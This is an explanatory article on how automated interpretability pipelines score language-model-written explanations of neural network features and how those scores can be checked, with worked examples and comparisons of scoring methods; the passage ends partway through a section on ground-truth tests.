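# Checking automated scores for explanations of neural network features

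## Feature explanations, their scores, and what it means to check a score

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe the internal parts of neural networks in words. One model reads passages that activate a given part and writes a short explanation, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Another model uses that explanation to predict when the part will be active on new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the explanation's score. Research groups use these scores to choose explanations, to find parts of a network worth studying, and to argue that one method of decomposing a network is better than another. These uses assume that truer explanations get higher scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls testing this assumption meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation method.

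### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes long lists of numbers for every token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. Anyone with access to the model can measure this number exactly on any text, but it is hard to work out what the number is for.

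Many neurons do not respond to any single pattern that a person would recognise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual hypothesis is that they arise from superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

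Bricken and colleagues use a toy calculation to show that polysemantic neurons can also lower a model's loss without any such crowding. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two contexts.

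The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of activations for one token, **b** is a constant offset, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed pattern across that list, and fᵢ(**x**) is a non-negative number for how strongly pattern i is present. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the amount of activity among the fᵢ, so almost all of them are zero on any given token. Each fᵢ is a feature of the SAE (often called a "latent"), and the whole set is its dictionary. A neuron and an SAE feature are both single numbers that one can measure on any input, so the same explain-and-score methods work on both, and the word "feature" can cover both.

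Dictionaries have far too many features for people to label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Labeling the remaining twelve million or so at five minutes each would take one person nearly 500 working years. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million features for Google's Gemma 3 models, covering every layer of five model sizes.

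In 2023, OpenAI gave the same reason for using GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The cost has since fallen considerably. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate that explaining a million features with their open-source pipeline costs $200.

### From activations to a score

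In an invented example, feature number 4,117 in a dictionary of 16,000 fires on citrus fruit in recipes, though nobody knows that yet. Researchers run the network over ten million tokens of ordinary text and record every place where the feature is above zero. They take 40 short passages from around those places, mark the tokens on which the feature fired, and give the passages to the explainer, the model that writes the explanation. These sizes are the ones Paulo and colleagues used. Lemons happen to dominate the sample, so the explainer writes "mentions of lemons".

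The scorer then receives the explanation and ten new passages, without their activations. The feature fired in five of the passages and stayed at zero in the other five. The scorer correctly identifies four of the five passages where the feature fired, but misses a recipe for key lime pie. It correctly rules out four of the other five, but wrongly predicts that the feature fired in a story about a used car that turned out to be a lemon. Eight correct predictions out of ten give a score of 0.8. If the explainer had written "citrus fruit as an ingredient in a recipe", the scorer would probably have got all ten right.

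Real pipelines give the scorer different tasks. OpenAI had it predict an activation strength for every token and then correlated the predictions with the true activations, while many later pipelines have it answer a yes-or-no question like the one above. Real explanations also tend to be less tidy. One from Paulo and colleagues begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions returns, reversals and shifts in position.

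The score of 0.8 depended on several things. The explanation was too narrow, because it left out limes, and too broad, because it included the car. A weaker scorer might have made mistakes even with a good explanation, and another draw of ten passages might have contained neither the pie nor the car, in which case "mentions of lemons" would have scored 1.0. If the feature had responded to a jumble of unrelated things, no short explanation would have done well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to the whole procedure because it is hard to separate the making and scoring of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature itself. The same problem affects OpenAI's results, in which only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI suggested that low scores could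 come from the neurons, some of which may do things too complex for a short text to describe, and from the explanations, since GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did.

### Two sides of faithfulness

An explanation of a feature can be faithful in two ways. It has input-side faithfulness if it accurately describes what activates the feature, and output-side faithfulness if it accurately describes how the model's output changes when the feature is stronger or weaker.

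An explanation of which inputs activate a feature can be wrong in two ways. The feature may fire on text that doesn't fit the explanation, or fail to fire on text that does. Bricken and colleagues checked for both errors in a feature they labelled "Arabic script", which was easier to test because a simple program can recognise Arabic characters. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. So when the feature fires, the label usually fits. But the feature did not fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a related feature did. Checking for this second kind of error is much harder for abstract concepts, because someone has to collect text about the concept without bias. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble doing this at scale.

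The inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output can fit the same explanation. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other errors in program code, but not on typos in English prose. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model answered as though the bug were not there.

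What activates a feature can also differ from what the feature does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. "Business competition" describes the input side accurately but misses the output side, and one needs both to see that the feature has to do with trade wars and bidding wars. The 0.8 for the lemon explanation measures only the input side, since nobody in that example changed the feature to see how the output would change. OpenAI acknowledged that its own method has the same limit. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model produce a capital letter next or count sentences, and its activations alone don't show which.

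It helps to treat an explanation as a hypothesis, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) does in its survey of 138 studies. The survey grades the support for a feature description. A description that fits a few selected activating passages has weak support. One that predicts which unseen passages activate the feature and which don't has moderate support. Strong support requires near-miss passages and counterexamples, plus evidence that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By that standard, the lemon explanation had moderate support, and the used car example supplied a little of the evidence needed for strong support. Even strong support concerns only the description. The survey treats whether the model relies on the feature in its normal computation as a separate claim that needs its own tests.

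### Reliability and validity

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies concepts for judging scores from educational testing theory to automatic scores for generated text. It distinguishes random error, which changes from one measurement to the next and averages out, from systematic error, which shifts the score in the same direction every time. A reliable score has little random error, so it comes out much the same when someone repeats the measurement with a different draw of passages or another run of the scorer. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, and systematic error reduces it.

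In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and random error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Reliability limits validity, because the correlation between a score and the standard used to check it cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if an explanation score has a reliability of 0.36 and the human ratings used as the standard have a reliability of 0.81, the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.54, even if both measure the same thing.

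A reliable score is not necessarily valid. Counting the words in each explanation, for example, would give a perfectly repeatable score that doesn't measure faithfulness. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanation scores change when the pipeline changes. They describe the result as bearing only on reliability, which they call a precondition for any claim of validity.

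Xiao and colleagues also use an idea from the testing theory of psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued that we validate the inference someone draws from a score rather than the score itself. A driving test can be valid for deciding who may drive but useless for deciding who should race. The distinction matters for feature explanations because people draw quite different inferences from the same score.

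### One number, several uses

Researchers sometimes use scores to choose between explanations of a single feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount that the research lab Transluce generated several descriptions of each neuron in a Llama model and kept whichever scored best. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) go further in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, where an agent proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and then writes prompts to test them. Researchers also use scores to rank features, for instance to find the well-understood ones before steering a model with them or tracing a circuit. Others average the scores over many features to compare explainers or whole dictionaries.

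A flaw in the scorer can distort some of these uses and leave others intact. Suppose the scorer handles program code badly, which lowers the score of every code-related feature by 0.2. The better of two explanations of the same code feature will still score higher, and two explainers can still be compared fairly on the same set of features. But code features will rank below prose features whose explanations are no better, and a dictionary with more code features will look worse than a comparable one with fewer.

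Random error does its damage elsewhere. It largely cancels in an average over hundreds of features, while a ranking takes the full force of it. van der Ben and colleagues saw this in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The mean of one common score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text. Yet the ten best-scoring features on one random draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as chance would produce. A reader who saw only the stable means would never suspect it. (Stable means don't rescue the comparison of dictionaries either, since the differences between types of SAE turned out smaller than the effects of pipeline choices.)

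So each use needs its own check. For choosing explanations, one holds the feature fixed and tests whether the more faithful explanation scores higher. For ranking features, one tests whether their order agrees with some independent order. For comparing dictionaries, one tests whether a difference in average score reflects a real difference between the dictionaries. This last check is badly needed because there are few other ways to compare dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues say they lack a gold-standard way to assess a dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues looked for a satisfactory metric and didn't find one. Researchers have used explanation scores instead. SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, includes one, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses as its measure of interpretability.

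Researchers do not always check scores in a way that fits how they use them. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, compares training methods by the scores of 128 sampled features per dictionary and concludes that the new method leaves interpretability about the same. In support, it reports that the scoring model matched human answers 97.3% of the time, and that its scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with those of a stronger model, calculated separately for each training method. The human comparison shows that the model can stand in for a person on the scoring task, and the correlations concern how features rank within a dictionary. Neither directly tests whether a difference between two dictionaries' average scores is meaningful, which the paper's conclusion depends on.

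### The precedent from translation

Machine translation went through a similar process earlier. Human ratings of translations were slow and expensive, and in 2002 researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, an automatic metric that counts the short word sequences a machine translation shares with human reference translations. With BLEU, developers could test a change to a system in minutes. Within a few years, the organisers of the field's annual workshop, WMT, were also testing the metrics each year by collecting human judgements of competing systems and checking which metrics agreed with them. Summarization followed a similar course with the metric ROUGE. Agreement with people became the usual test of a metric, though Xiao and colleagues warn that human ratings in this field also have problems with consistency and reproducibility.

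Paulo and Belrose also treat human evaluation as the gold standard for feature explanations, and accept a language model as judge only so far as it agrees with people. But people can't compare an explanation with a feature directly, as a bilingual reader can compare a translation with the original. A person who studies 40 passages about lemons has the same evidence as the explainer and may well make the same mistake. To judge an explanation of how the feature affects the model's output, the person would have to run experiments, because the passages hardly help. Some features may also have no verbal explanation. In a test by Paulo and Belrose, people saw five passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick out the one that didn't. Without seeing an explanation, they succeeded 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The two researchers argue that people can grasp a feature's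 pattern without a sentence that sums it up.

Features are easier than translations in one respect, because we can measure a feature's activation on any text and the effect of changing it, while no instrument measures the meaning of a sentence. But a feature's explanation is still open to interpretation. Two careful scorers who both have the feature's exact activation could disagree about whether "citrus fruit as an ingredient in a recipe" covers a bottle of lemonade in a cake. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports a criticism by Huang and colleagues that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague, and that a formal notation such as a programming language might work better.

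## How the automated scores are computed

Automated scoring methods differ in where the test text comes from and in what task the scorer is given. Most have the scorer predict the feature's activity on existing text. Some have a model write new text to fit the explanation, then measure whether the feature responds. These choices determine which mistakes lower the score, so two methods can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

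### Simulation

The oldest of the widely used scores comes from OpenAI's project on GPT-2, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their scorer, which they call a simulator, reads the explanation and a passage and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations. If *a*ₜ is the true activation on token *t* and *s*ₜ the predicted one, then

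$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages and the sums run over the tokens of all the test passages pooled together. Pooling solves a practical problem. If the neuron stays at zero throughout a passage, its activation has no variance there, and the correlation for that passage alone would require dividing by zero. Pooling also means that the scorer earns credit for telling active passages from silent ones, as well as for finding the right token within a passage.

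A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the predictions don't have to match whether a neuron peaks at 0.4 or at 40. A high score depends mostly on predicting the large activations well, because they contribute most to the sums used to compute the correlation.

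A neuron's score depends heavily on which passages go into the test. Neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also computed "top-and-random" scores, which use a mix of random passages and passages that activate the neuron most strongly. They also used this mix to see how well the method would work if someone solved the problem of polysemantic neurons. Scores were still low for most neurons. The average in layer 10 of GPT-2 was 0.147.

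Paulo and colleagues describe top-and-random sampling as the standard in the literature. They say it reduces random error with little computation but introduces bias, because strongly activating passages make up a far larger share of the test than of ordinary text.

### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are almost always zero. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of the variation in such features is between "off" and "on", so a scorer could capture most of it by predicting when the feature fires, then assigning the average strength to predicted firings and zero elsewhere. They conclude that an explanation should work as a classifier that separates text where the feature fires from text where it doesn't. Detection and fuzzing both test how well it does so.

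For detection, the researchers collect passages of 32 tokens. In the main experiments, 100 passages activate the feature and 100 do not. The activating passages include ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. The scorer reads the explanation and five unmarked passages at a time, in shuffled order, and returns a list of ones and zeros. The detection score is the share of correct answers.

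EleutherAI, the research group where this pipeline originated, published an earlier version in July 2024 that used 50 activating and 20 silent passages. On that mix, a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on silent ones, which gives the same scorer 50%. Other papers report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer can only answer yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

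Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can tell which tokens activate the feature, which detection does not require. The scorer sees passages with certain tokens between markers and judges whether the marks are right. In a correctly marked passage, the markers surround the tokens on which the feature fired. For the wrongly marked passages, EleutherAI marked random tokens on which the feature did not fire, matching the average number of marked tokens in a correctly marked passage. All seventy test passages activated the feature, fifty with correct marks and twenty with wrong ones. When EleutherAI's researchers looked at individual features, they found that the scorer did very badly on the wrongly marked passages. This surprised them because the wrong marks were random.

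An explanation can score well on one of these tests and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe an explanation about verbs that connect a subject with further information about it, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A scorer can easily match a marked "is" to this explanation, but most English sentences contain linking verbs, so the explanation does little to identify the passages that activate the feature. Another feature responded to web addresses containing query parameters, and its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. A marked link is easy to recognise, but simulation requires the scorer to identify which parts of the link activate the feature.

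### The "stop" feature, scored by hand

An explanation can go wrong in two ways, by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word 'stop'" is too broad an explanation of this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The example goes back to Bills and colleagues, who credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

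Our example has eight invented passages of five words each, and we treat each word as a token. We assume that the feature has the same strength whenever it fires and that the scorer follows the explanation exactly.

| Passage | The feature fires on | Broad explanation predicts | Narrow explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music | stop | stop | stop |
| We don't stop for lunch | stop | stop | stop |
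| They won't stop calling me | stop | stop | nothing |
| It won't stop raining today | stop | stop | nothing |
| Wait at the bus stop | nothing | stop | nothing |
| She bought two red apples | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| The meeting starts at noon | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Prices rose again in March | nothing | nothing | nothing |

For simulation, the scorer makes 40 predictions. Using the broad explanation, it identifies all four active tokens but adds one false alarm at the bus stop, for a Pearson correlation of 0.88. Using the narrow explanation, it identifies two of the four with no false alarms, for a correlation of 0.69. For detection, it classifies seven of eight passages correctly with the broad explanation and six with the narrow one.

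For fuzzing, each of the four activating passages appears twice, once with "stop" marked and once with the last word marked. With the broad explanation, the scorer judges all eight correctly. With the narrow one, it rejects the two correct marks after "won't", so it gets six right.

| Explanation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
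| the word "stop" (too broad) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The broad explanation's mistake doesn't affect its fuzzing score, because the fuzzing test doesn't include the bus stop passage. The mistake lowers the other two scores only because the invented sample includes that passage. If another unrelated sentence replaced it, the broad explanation would score 1.00 on all three, the same as the correct one.

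A real test would usually not include the bus stop example. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, a hundred random passages of 32 tokens have about a one in four chance of containing it at all. Paulo and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that random passages where the feature is inactive cannot show whether it responds to a token everywhere or only in certain contexts. EleutherAI tried to find harder passages by taking text that activates similar features of the same dictionary, but left the results in an appendix because the attempt did not properly account for features that fire together.

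EleutherAI also says that simulation is biased toward recall, the share of the feature's real activations that the explanation predicts, at the expense of precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. The formula itself doesn't have this bias. For a feature that is either on or off and rarely on, the correlation is approximately

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

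which treats the two alike. The bias comes from the sampling. Suppose that in ordinary text only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", half of them after each. On a very large random sample, the broad explanation has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.32. The narrow one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and scores about 0.71. Their order is now the reverse of the one in the table. Top-and-random sampling hides the broad explanation's false alarms, because in the strongest passages "stop" always follows one of the two words and in the random ones it hardly ever appears.

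### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues also proposed two scores that don't ask the scorer any question. For surprisal, they use a base language model, one that has only learned to continue text. They place the explanation *z* before a passage **x** and read off the probability that the model gives to the passage. Then they do the same with a dummy explanation *z̃*, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the explanation's value for that passage:

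$$v(\mathbf{x}) = \log p(\mathbf{x}\mid z) - \log p(\mathbf{x}\mid \tilde z)$$

If the explanation is about banks, a sentence about a bank's board of directors should become less surprising, and *v* should be positive. The surprisal score is the AUC of *v*, which is the probability that a random activating passage has a higher *v* than a random silent one. The sum runs over every token in the passage, which works well for features that respond to a subject. For the "stop" feature, the explanation mainly helps to predict one word out of 32, and chance shifts in the probabilities of the other 31 can easily outweigh that improvement.

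For the embedding score, a small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures what the text is about. It does the same with the explanation, phrased as a search query. A passage counts as a predicted match if its vector points in nearly the same direction as the query's, and the score is again an AUC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

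All five scores were computed for the same 800 explanations, and the resulting rankings were compared using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing, 0.79 between surprisal and embedding, and 0.15 between simulation and surprisal. Detection fell in between, at 0.44 with simulation and 0.71 with embedding. The methods therefore form roughly two groups, with simulation and fuzzing depending more on which token activates the feature, and surprisal and embedding more on what the passage is about.

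The embedding and simulation scores for a single feature can differ widely. One explanation, about words that indicate direction, movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but in one of them the simulator marked "waited" and missed "to close down", where the feature had fired. Another explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.43 on embedding and 0.73 on simulation. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but that sentence has little in common with a description of conjunctions.

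### What the scores cost

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. The plain method has the scorer write these out one after another. Bills and colleagues found a shortcut that obtains all the predictions in a single pass, from the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt. Providers of the leading closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so the shortcut works only with models that researchers can run themselves or that expose them. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time:

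| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, single pass | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scores cost about $50 for the same number of features. Prices have changed since, but the token counts still show the relative cost. The gap between simulation and detection may be even wider than the rows show. Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but simulation scores were higher on average with Claude. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of detection with Llama to the cost of simulation with Claude, which is more than fifty times as high.

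Even detection costs far more than writing the explanations. At these prices, scoring a million features on 100 passages each would cost nearly $5,900, while Paulo and colleagues quote $200 for explaining them. This creates pressure to use fewer passages per feature.

### Scores from newly written text

Existing text may contain few passages that test an explanation well. A generation-based score avoids this by having a model write the test. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) did so in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*. Their method covers anything that turns text into a single number, including a neuron or the response of a small region of a person's brain. A language model writes twenty sentences, ten that fit the explanation and ten unrelated ones. The researchers run all twenty through the feature *f* and compute

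$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)]-\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

where Text⁺ are the fitting sentences, Text⁻ the unrelated ones, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the feature over ordinary text. For 1,500 dictionary features in each layer of BERT, an early language model, the average score was 1.77, so fitting sentences raised the feature by nearly two standard deviations.

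Measuring the score in units of σ_f makes it hard to compare features. Suppose an explanation is perfect, so that the feature fires at full strength on every fitting sentence and stays at zero on every unrelated one. If the feature fires on a quarter of ordinary passages, the explanation scores about 2.3. If it fires on one passage in a thousand, σ_f is much smaller and the explanation scores about 32. The score is safer for its original purpose, choosing among explanations of the same feature.

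Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to vision networks in *CoSy*. They give the explanation to an image generator, run the generated pictures through the network, and compare the neuron's responses to them with its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs. One of their two formulas, much like the one above, divides the difference in mean response by the standard deviation of the control responses. The other is an AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. Its maximum is 1 however rarely the neuron fires.

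Both methods build the test of an explanation from that explanation alone. Atkinson and Feucht describe a different arrangement in MAIA, an automated agent that experiments on vision networks. To compare three explanations of a neuron, a language model writes fourteen image descriptions for each, half of them meant to activate the neuron. Another copy of the model is then given one explanation at a time and chooses the seven descriptions most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely from all 42. This also tests each explanation on images described for the other two.

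Generation-based scoring penalizes explanations that are too broad, the opposite of the mistake that detection penalizes. If a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a model asked for ten sentences containing "stop" will perhaps write two that activate it. If the model is asked for "stop" after "don't", all ten will activate it. The narrower explanation scores much higher because nobody tests whether the feature also fires after "won't". EleutherAI warned of this problem after trying a version that counts how many of ten generated sentences activate the feature. It also found that a significant fraction of 300 explanations failed to produce activating sentences. Those explanations may have lacked essential context, or the model that wrote the sentences may have been too weak to use it.

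### The four measures of FADE

Since the methods miss different mistakes, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) combine several in *FADE*, which gives each explanation four separate scores.

Clarity is a generation-based score. A language model writes passages that fit the explanation, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on natural text. If *P* is the probability that a written passage activates the feature more strongly than a natural one, clarity is |2*P* − 1|, so it is 0 when the feature doesn't distinguish the two kinds of text and 1 when it separates them completely. The absolute value allows for neurons whose activation falls when a concept is present. As printed, the formula for *P* counts only pairs in which the written passage has the strictly higher activation, so a feature that stayed at zero on every passage would get *P* = 0 and a clarity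 of 1. Counting each tie as half corrects this, giving *P* = 1/2 and a clarity of 0.

Responsiveness and purity are computed from natural text only. The standard set-up uses 500 passages, 50 from among the most strongly activating and the rest from lower in the activation range. A language model that sees the explanation but not the activations rates each passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present, and 2 if it is clearly present. Puri and colleagues then discard the passages rated 1. Models often disagree about these partial cases. When GPT-4o gave a 1, the smaller GPT-4o mini did the same only 45% of the time, compared with 93% for zeros and 79% for twos.

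Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining passages, comparing those that contain the concept with those that don't. Purity asks how exclusive the feature's strong activations are to the concept. Starting from the strongest activation, the researchers lower a threshold step by step. At each step *j* they compute the precision *p*ⱼ, the share of passages above the threshold that contain the concept, and the recall *r*ⱼ, the share of all concept passages that lie above it. Purity is the average precision:

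$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

These measures use the language model's ratings as the correct answers and the feature's activations as the predictions, which is the reverse of detection.

The "stop" feature shows why it helps to have more than one score. On the eight passages above, with bus stops counted as clear cases of the word "stop", the broad explanation has a purity of 0.93 and the narrow one 0.50. But the broad explanation has a clarity of only about 0.2, because two in ten of its sentences activate the feature and natural text almost never does, while the narrow one has a clarity of about 1. Puri and colleagues found the same pattern in a real feature, which responds to the expression "under someone's belt". An explainer had labelled it "belt", which scored low on clarity but high on responsiveness and purity.

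Low purity is more ambiguous. The narrow explanation scored 0.50 because the feature also fires after "won't", which the explanation leaves out. A polysemantic feature, one that responds to several unrelated things, would get the same score. Puri and colleagues usually read low purity as a sign of polysemanticity.

The fourth measure is called faithfulness, but it covers only the output side. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50 (for an SAE feature, they scale its largest observed value instead) and let the model continue 50 passages for 30 tokens each. A language model rates the continuations for the concept. With *R*₀ as the share that express it when the feature is set to zero, and *R*_max as the largest share at any of the factors,

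$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

This is the slowest of the four scores, so by default the program computes it only for explanations that reach at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. For a Gemma dictionary of 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues' own explanations averaged 0.57 on clarity, 0.78 on responsiveness, 0.69 on purity and 0.17 on faithfulness.

They also compared the measures with simulation, using Transluce's explanations of neurons in a Llama model. They took the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores and scored their explanations on FADE. Clarity and responsiveness were only marginally higher than for all the sampled neurons, and purity was lower. This fits the "stop" example, in which simulation on top-and-random passages can give a perfect score to an explanation that would score lower on other tests.

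### Which scores researchers use now

Detection has become the usual choice for comparing dictionaries, largely through *SAEBench*, in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran eight kinds of evaluation on more than 200 dictionaries, including a detection score with GPT-4o mini as the judge. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the steps. The judge first sees 15 windows of 21 tokens with the active tokens marked, and writes an explanation. It then gets the explanation and 14 new, unmarked windows, and lists those in which it expects the feature to fire. Ten of the 14 are random, two come from the feature's strongest activations, and two are sampled with more weight on stronger activations. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly, so a feature's score can take only fifteen values, 1/14 apart. *Does higher interpretability imply better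 utility?* averages the scores of 100 features to get one number per dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell types of SAE apart by their automated interpretability scores.

Some recent work on writing better explanations uses FADE. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use it for every evaluation in *Circuit Insights*, which derives explanations from a network's weights and the connections between features. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free text with a structured language for describing features, reports detection scores and FADE's four measures. A few researchers avoid language-model judges. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) measure how dictionaries respond to pairs of contrasting stories, and their results have a rank correlation of over 0.7 with SAEBench's.

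Papers sometimes use the same name for scores they compute differently. The detection score of van der Ben and colleagues is an AUC over the ten strongest passages and ten random ones, so it leaves out the weak activations that make up much of Paulo and colleagues' test and are harder to classify. Van der Ben and colleagues write that in simulation the scorer predicts an activation for every token, but the prompt they print is for one number per text, which would make it a graded form of detection. They also reuse Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt, in which the scorer is instructed to answer 1 "if the sentence is correctly labeled". Detection passages have no labels, and the phrase belongs in the fuzzing prompt.

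## Testing scores where the right explanation is known

If two scores rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, at most one can be right about which is more faithful. The simplest way to check is to use a feature whose correct explanation is known. An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has one output neuron per class, and its "flamingo" neuron has been trained to respond to flamingos. A good score should rate "flamingo" above any wrong explanation of that neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests on this idea and applied them to 18 scoring formulas. Most failed, including some behind widely used scores.

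### Two lists of numbers

The comparison was possible because most scores have the same structure. Take a set of *n* inputs, such as passages or images. One list, **a**, holds the feature's activation on each input. A second list, **c**, holds a number from 0 to 1 for how far the explanation applies to each input. Oikarinen and colleagues call these the activation vector and the concept vector. A score is then some formula, or metric, *M* applied to the pair:

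$$\text{score} = s_M(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{c})$$

They fitted 19 earlier studies into this scheme. The studies differ in their formula, the source of **c**, whether each entry stands for a token, a pixel or a whole input, and which inputs they use. In simulation, **c** holds the scorer's predicted activations and the formula is the Pearson correlation. In detection, **c** holds the scorer's yes-or-no answers and the formula is accuracy. In CoSy, **c** is 1 for pictures generated from the explanation and 0 for the control photographs.

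Under this scheme, many human studies measure recall, the share of a neuron's activations that the explanation covers. In a common design, raters see only the images that activate the neuron most strongly and judge whether the explanation fits them, so the score leaves out images that don't activate it.

The scheme doesn't cover evaluations of how a feature affects the model's output, or scores that compare the wording of an explanation with a reference description. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust such comparisons because many neurons have no single correct description.

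### The pets neuron

The opening example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron fires on the first three, so its correct explanation is "pet". Precision is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the explanation applies, divided by the number where the explanation applies. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the same count by the number of pictures where the neuron fires, the explanation applies, or both.

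| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

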